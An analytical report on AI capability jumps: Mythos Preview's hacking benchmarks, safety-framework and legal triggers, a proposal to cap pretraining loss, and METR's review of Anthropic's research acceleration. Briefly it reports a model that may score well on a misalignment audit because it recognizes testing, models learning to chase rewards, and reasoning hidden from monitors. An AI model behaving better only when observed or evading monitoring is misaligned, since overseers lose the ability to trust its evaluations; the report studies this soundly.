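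Mythos Preview was probably a one-time jump in general capability for Anthropic, worth three to five months of the company's usual progress. "A striking leap in scores" over Opus 4.6 is therefore a fair description, but the scores don't show an acceleration, or a jump for AI as a whole. The best explanation for the pattern is that Mythos Preview is a larger model, and that the gap is partly due to the choice of tests.

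### Anthropic's hacking tests

The hacking claim rests on different evidence. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, an older set of security exercises, so that test could no longer measure improvement. In its April card, Anthropic put more weight on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw in an open-source program when given a description of it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on the 1,507 tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.

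That gain of 16 percentage points soon shrank to nine. Anthropic revised the score for Opus 4.6 to 0.74 in the card for Opus 4.7, according to the appendix of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 0.82, almost the same as Mythos Preview.

The test that best fits the phrase "step-change" uses flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla has since fixed. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made the task into a benchmark of 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes. The setup leaves out some of the browser's most important defences, so a success in the test would not be enough to break into a real user's computer.

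Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 70.8% of attempts. Anthropic found that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from, so the 250 attempts were much less varied than one would expect from their number. A small improvement that lets a model exploit those two flaws reliably will therefore raise its score from close to zero to very high.

Anthropic then ran the test again without those two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than it had on the full test, apparently because it had been wasting attempts on the two removed flaws, which it recognized as promising but couldn't exploit. Across both versions, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. That is still a large improvement, but the number of flaws exploited describes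 the evidence better than a rise from almost nothing to 70.8%.

Anthropic's June card allows a wider comparison, with safeguards off for the Mythos models:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggers the described flaw | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: share of steps achieved | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finds any crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
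| OSS-Fuzz: reaches a serious level of control | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |

All-or-nothing scoring probably exaggerates the Firefox result, since Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but failed to finish the exploit. ExploitBench gives partial credit by dividing each exploit into 16 steps, so a model that gets halfway scores about half. Mythos Preview keeps a large lead there too, and GPT-5.5 scored only 34%, so the scoring rule doesn't fully explain the jump in building exploits.

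### AISI's tests

AISI independently tested the model, first on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

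This first success was a smaller change than it sounds. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. Three successes against none is also weak evidence with only ten attempts per model. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is more informative.

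AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten. No model had finished the second simulation before, and AISI didn't see Mythos 5 do it either. GPT-5.5 finished the company network three times, as did the early version of Mythos Preview.

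The model improved substantially between two versions with the same name, so testers could reasonably disagree about whether GPT-5.5 was just as good, depending on which version they had used.

AISI also measures a time horizon for hacking, at 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. The size of the gap can't be determined, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text it could process. AISI didn't know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

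All of these tests are easier than attacking a well-run organization, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Scores were still rising at the highest computing budget AISI tried, however, so the results may understate what a determined user could achieve.

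### Epoch AI's hacking index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind the ECI. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

*How good is Mythos?* had also pooled several hacking tests but got a very different answer. It estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months, and that GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead. Epoch AI's index has two advantages. It separates the early version of Mythos Preview from the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and the early version is indeed close to GPT-5.5. It also includes newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and the similar ExploitGym.

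The two analyses also disagree about CyberGym. The post treats the near-tie with GPT-5.5 there as the strongest evidence against a large jump, assuming that both models still had plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI suspects the test is essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw.

Anthropic's June figures support Epoch AI. Mythos Preview triggered the described flaw in 83.1% of tasks but crashed the program in some way in 97.1%, so in most of its failures it crashed the program without triggering the described flaw. If unclear instructions cause many of those failures, even a much better model would score only slightly higher, and a near-tie on CyberGym would be almost no evidence of which model is stronger.

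Epoch AI's index has weaknesses. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a benchmark that Anthropic created. Labs supplied some of the scores. The interval is wide and overlaps GPT-5.5's. Still, the lower end is three months, and the trend covers every lab, so catching up with rivals can't explain the result.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

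The index mostly measures exploitation, but Anthropic also claimed a step change in finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public, unsaturated benchmark for that skill, so it looked at how many flaws organizations reported. Across 21 notable organizations, the count of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

That rise coincides with Mythos Preview, but also with a lot of new spending. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much extra searching. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

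Users' reports also leave it unclear whether the model was a step change. Mozilla said it was as good as elite human researchers but had found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The security company Palo Alto Networks used the phrase "a step-change in capability," but according to The Decoder it was describing several recent models, including Opus 4.7 and a version of GPT-5.5.

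Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to measuring both skills at once. The model has to find and exploit a flaw in a fully updated program, with no hint about where to look. Mythos Preview found a crash in 76.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a modest gap. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, which requires taking over the program's execution, on 12 targets, and Opus 4.8 on none. Mythos Preview's advantage grows as the task moves from finding a flaw to exploiting it.

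In hacking, "step-change" is accurate for building exploits but unproven for finding flaws. Mythos Preview was probably several months ahead of every lab's trend in exploitation. In finding flaws, Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Both improvements save defenders time, but they amount to less than the system card claims.

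Larger model size could also explain the exploitation result, since Opus 4.8 came out later but remained far behind Mythos Preview. As for a lasting change of pace, Mythos 5 improved clearly on the Firefox test but only slightly on most others, and AISI found it similar to Mythos Preview overall. However, OpenAI reports that its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. If OpenAI scored the test the same way as Anthropic, a competitor passed Mythos Preview's 69% within about four months.

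## When a jump triggers duties under safety frameworks and law

Labs' safety frameworks and the newer AI laws impose duties when a model meets a relative or absolute trigger, whether or not the lab calls it a "leap" or "step change". A *relative trigger* depends on how a new model compares with the last one the lab assessed. An *absolute trigger* applies when a model has a specified dangerous capability or took more than a specified amount of computation to train, even if it is only a small advance on its predecessor.

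Safety frameworks depend mainly on absolute triggers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading labs founded, says that developers "prespecify capabilities" that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing for such an ability takes a lot of expert time, so labs don't want to repeat all the tests for every small update. Relative triggers determine when they must repeat them.

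### Multiples of effective compute

The early frameworks set numerical triggers for testing models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests at every twofold increase in effective compute. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

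Effective compute counts better methods as well as more hardware, so a lab can reach any of these multiples without buying a single chip. The time it takes is:

months = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(yearly growth)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that training methods become roughly six times as efficient each year. Suppose that rate holds and the lab's hardware stays the same.

| First framework | Multiple | Time to reach it through efficiency alone |
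|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 4.6 months |
| Anthropic | 4 | 9.3 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 12 months |

The time needed to reach the fourfold trigger depends on the assumed growth rate. It is 15 months if efficiency only triples each year, but about five months if efficiency grows sixfold and the lab also quadruples its training compute each year.

A model can trigger a new assessment without a capability jump. If the lab in the example releases a model every three months, each has about 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. Measured from the last model that went through the full tests, the multiples are 1.6, 2.4, 3.8 and 6.0, so the fourth release triggers a new assessment. But a launch post normally compares a model with its immediate predecessor, and by that comparison the fourth release is the same size of step as the other three.

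A model can also improve a lot without reaching the multiple, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in June 2024 when it far outscored Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's coding test. Anthropic's October 2024 revision partly addressed this by requiring a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In the worked example, the second condition would normally be met first. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If they couldn't establish that the model was safely below a capability threshold, the company had to apply stricter safeguards.

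Reasoning models exposed the same weakness in rules based on scale. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. The three labs have since replaced their multiples with verbal descriptions.

### The main rules

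The table gives the main trigger in each rule, with the date of the version described.

| Rule | Main trigger | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Relative: release of a "significantly more capable" model | Anthropic | A published discussion of how the model changes the risk analysis |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Absolute: "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
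| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Absolute: a "Critical Capability Level" | Google DeepMind | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before external launch |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (July 2025) | Absolute: more than 10²⁵ training operations, then risk tiers that the company defines | The company, under the European Commission's supervision | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment and a report on the model |
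| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Absolute: more than 10²⁶ training operations | The developer; the state attorney general enforces | A transparency report at release; for large developers, also a published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect January 1, 2027) | Absolute: more than 10²⁶ training operations | The developer; the state attorney general enforces | A published framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

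Several of these rules combine absolute and relative triggers. Anthropic's policy has absolute thresholds as well as a relative one. The scope of OpenAI's framework is partly relative, because it covers minor updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

Some absolute thresholds concern the pace of progress. OpenAI's framework places a model at Critical for self-improvement if, among other things, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. One of Google DeepMind's levels applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. Anthropic's equivalent is two years of progress in one. An acceleration could meet these thresholds even if no single release looked dramatic, but a level jump wouldn't, because progress continues at the old rate afterward.

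### What the policy required for Mythos Preview

Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must explain how that model's "capabilities and propensities affect or change" the analysis. The clause does not specify a minimum capability gain.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic declared that the model met this description when compared with Claude Opus 4.6. This required Anthropic to publish an analysis, which it did in the card and in a separate update on alignment risk. The analysis covers four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. It thought catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if everyone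 could use Mythos Preview.

Anthropic nevertheless kept the model from general release. The card's abstract attributes this to the model's "large increase in capabilities," but a footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." The main reason was hacking, which isn't among the four risks, so Mythos Preview's best-supported jump was in a field where Anthropic's policy imposed no restriction on release. Someone who read only that Anthropic had withheld a model after a "striking leap" could easily assume that the model had crossed a threshold.

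Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic also held a 24-hour internal review, for the first time, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The clause about significantly more capable models applies on release, and by then staff had been using the model for six weeks.

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, includes hacking among its tracked categories, so rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026 triggered duties for OpenAI. Two labs can therefore report similar gains in the same field while only one has to act.

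### GPT-4.1 and "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, and advertised major improvements in coding in its announcement. The model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 21.4 percentage points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI published no system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model."

In the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic used strong language both in public and for compliance, but its policy required only an explanation. OpenAI, by contrast, advertised a large gain to customers, then cited the model's modest overall standing to explain why it wasn't publishing the usual safety document.

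The two statements are compatible. GPT-4.1 was a big advance on GPT-4o at coding, but OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, and it released o3 two days later. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave essentially this defence the following month, saying GPT-4.1 didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. The distinction had a precedent in the voluntary commitments OpenAI and other companies made at the White House in July 2023. Their promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's existing frontier.

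But OpenAI had used the same phrase in GPT-4.5's system card. Being behind the frontier evidently didn't determine whether a model got a card, so OpenAI was using its own discretion. A model below the frontier can also bring new risks if it's cheaper or easier to build into other products, and a comparison of overall capability doesn't measure that.

### Laws that count computation

The laws depend less on how a provider describes a model because their first trigger is a numerical threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, whether its provider calls it a leap or a minor update, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

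The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define their own risk tiers, based on what models can do, and must estimate when they expect to exceed the highest tier they have reached. They must also update their report on a model if they have grounds to believe that its risk analysis no longer holds. The Code lets a company do less evaluation if it shows that a new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, which depends partly on the new model being no more capable. A company that relies on this while advertising the new model as a breakthrough would need to explain how both claims can be true.

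California's SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI used "frontier" in a different sense for GPT-4.1. A model far behind the best can still exceed the law's threshold, and its developer must then publish a transparency report when releasing it. The law's heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

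Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. His statement appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, which notes that California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ as a threshold. Some of the year's most capable models may therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

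Anthropic publishes system cards for its major models anyway, and SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The gap matters more for a developer that stays below that threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding it in one training run. 凤凰网 also reported that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so the lower threshold would become outdated too.

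### Whether a phrase has triggered a duty

There appears to be no public case in which a launch phrase by itself triggered a duty under any of these rules. Mythos Preview comes closest, because its system card used the phrase "significantly more capable," which is also the wording of Anthropic's policy. After writing that, Anthropic could hardly deny that it owed the analysis. But the duty came from releasing such a model, so even if Anthropic had published only "a striking leap in scores," it would still have had to decide whether the model met the policy's test.

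Similarly, when OpenAI describes Astra's "significant jump in cyber capabilities," the duties come from the Critical classification in the same sentence. They would be the same without the words "significant jump."

The wording of a capability claim can break a rule more easily than it can trigger a duty. SB 53 prohibits frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A vague superlative is unlikely to violate that, but a company would have a weaker defense if it told customers its model could take over hardened networks while calling the hacking risk negligible in its transparency report. Regulators could also cite a launch post as evidence when questioning a company's risk assessment, though a sentence with a test and a score would be more useful to them than the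 word "leap."

### A proposal to limit pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of trigger, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs should use one measure of how well their models predict text to compare progress and inform shared safety standards.

During *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text that it hasn't seen. The *loss* is:

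loss = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model were always certain and right, the loss would be zero. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that GPT-4's loss was around 0.91. That is a perplexity of about 2.5, which means GPT-4 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. It typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. At a loss of 0.8, that probability is 45%.

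Pachocki associates this small change in loss with large changes in what models can do. He wrote that GPT-4's level of loss coincided with productive step-by-step reasoning, and that after losses fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics." Loss also saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. A lab can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, so it might give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

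Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. This would be an absolute trigger, but its consequence would be much stronger than that of most of the rules above, because a lab that reached the limit would have to stop there. The proposal doesn't specify the limit, the milestone or who would check compliance. Abu-Fadel notes that Sam Altman's praise for the proposal doesn't make it company policy.

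OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

At the new rate, a limit would apply much sooner. If the limit were 0.03 below a lab's current loss, the lab would have reached it in about 16 months at the old rate but would reach it in ten weeks at the new one.

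*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI admits its sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The blogger doubts that, but points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time.

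### Where loss and capability part

On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published the first reply from a rival lab, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan included Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool," but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan's figures, as 凤凰网 reported them, combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

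| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the public index, more than a year and a half of progress at the index's recent rate, but their losses are almost identical. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If labs had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

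Anthropic's own models show the same thing. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. (The labs measured loss on different text, so 0.279 doesn't mean that these models predicted better than OpenAI's.)

Faster progress on loss also doesn't always bring faster progress in capability. OpenAI's loss has been falling several times faster since early 2026, but METR found no comparable acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A sudden drop in loss is therefore weak evidence of an equally large jump in capability.

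These cases are a strong objection to using loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which includes "other measurements." He also listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties, along with comparing labs, connecting loss to tests that people can act on, and not knowing how low loss can go.

### How a lab could game the limit

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily inflate their measured loss. Labs normally have a reason to exaggerate their scores, but under this limit a higher loss would let them keep training. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model has learned. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product, which is what customers pay for,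 so the lab would lose almost nothing.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a lab could build a very capable model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never produces it. Because −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite. Any auditor would notice this, but the researchers expect subtler versions.

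Changing the tokens would be less obvious. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens and the model's errors on it add up to 200, for a loss of 0.80 per token. The lab switches to longer tokens, which cut the passage to 220. If the model predicts the passage exactly as well as before, the total is still 200, but the loss is now 0.91. By this measure, the model has gone from Pachocki's "transformative" level back to GPT-4's. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would prevent this particular trick.

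In other cases it may be unclear whether a lab is gaming the limit. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could change the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent auditors who can read the training code and data, and give a model some extra training to bring out abilities the lab had hidden. They think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the labs.

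Kaplan argues that a broad capability index is harder to game, because a lab could lower its score only by making its product worse or lying about the results. This argument is convincing for models on sale but less so for models a lab uses only internally. A lab could test those with a poor scaffold or little time to reason, which would lower the scores without changing the model. Kaplan's solution is to rely on embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's, who could examine unreleased models directly.

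### Side effects of limiting one stage

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push labs towards the more dangerous approach of applying much more reinforcement learning to a small, cheap base model. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways.

In support, Kaplan published results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell as the base models became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when observed. Four models from one lab are also weak evidence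 for a general rule.

There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve monitoring models too. He thinks limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning would be riskier.

Larsen and colleagues raise a different problem, which they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and those methods would accumulate unused. If efficiency continued to grow sixfold a year, a lab could train about 2.4 times as efficiently after a six-month pause. It could catch up quickly once the limit ended, and a competitor that stole the methods could do so earlier. The limit would still delay progress, and Larsen and colleagues favour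 the proposal on balance. They would like it much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They think it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, so a limit on loss alone might not hold progress back for long.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports a waiting period between training a powerful internal model and using it to develop the next one. This would tie a duty to the model's first use inside the lab, weeks or months before there is a launch post to check.

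## The dispute over whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace

Kaplan's list of measures includes how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic already has a threshold based on this kind of measure. In early November 2026, people looking at much the same evidence disagreed about whether the company had crossed it, and Anthropic changed its answer in just over a week.

### What the threshold requires

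The current definition comes from the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the other is a doubling in the pace of progress. The dispute is about the second.

Under the second test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year. The baseline reflects both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to its research and the fastest sustained progress it has observed under those conditions. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

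Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models had been improving by 13.6 points a year on the AECI, the company's capability index. Doubling that pace would mean gaining about 27 points a year, so a one-time jump in capability wouldn't be enough. The policy also distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold mostly involve monitoring and testing. In what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, it would record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and externally reviewed risk reports.

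Anthropic also plans to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programs combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of that goal, for the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, as complete on October 6. None of these measures limits the training of new models. The policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

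### Anthropic's account from February to August

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made a narrower argument, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In its May review, METR objected that this argument missed the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before it could fully automate it.

METR also criticized the framing of the staff survey and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

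By then Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos Preview, a model well above its earlier trend. The card gave four reasons for denying that AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, two of which matter most for the later dispute. First, Anthropic could trace the gains it had identified to its human researchers. Second, staff reported in a survey that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would speed up progress by less than a factor of two.

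Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the survey figure literally. On that reading, AI would help Anthropic as much as having technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The author considered that very unlikely. A fourfold gain on coding alone would be much easier to believe, but coding is only part of a researcher's job.

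In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate productivity from output instead of opinion. Kwa applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer, and all of them implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before and no wordier, an assumption Anthropic had cautioned against. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

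Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to July 15. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

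"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but no measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR published that criticism on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold." According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July.

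The cause of the speed-up was also in doubt. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 acceleration, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends through mid-July. Under the policy, a doubling due entirely to hiring or computing power wouldn't count.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

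The assessment gives several answers, depending on the data and assumptions.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Team's overall judgment, using redacted evidence too | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

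The earlier pace is the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team shares the overall judgment, which applies to "well-specified tasks," those with clear instructions and easily graded results. METR was unsure how closely progress on those tasks matched progress on open-ended work.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and excludes the choice of models and the shape of the curve that turns benchmark results into points. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced the range from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to the public index, that other curves would space the models differently, therefore makes a large practical difference here.

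The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, in which case 1.9 would be misleading. Alternatively, other labs might tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including those models distorts the comparison. Readers can't decide between these explanations without the underlying scores.

METR also used a different baseline from the policy's threshold, averaging progress over 19 months rather than taking the *fastest* sustained progress before AI contributed much. The 19 months began around the time of the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, so they weren't slow for the field. But Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which METR acknowledged could make the later increase look larger. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 10% above its average, a ratio of 1.9 would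 fall to about 1.7.

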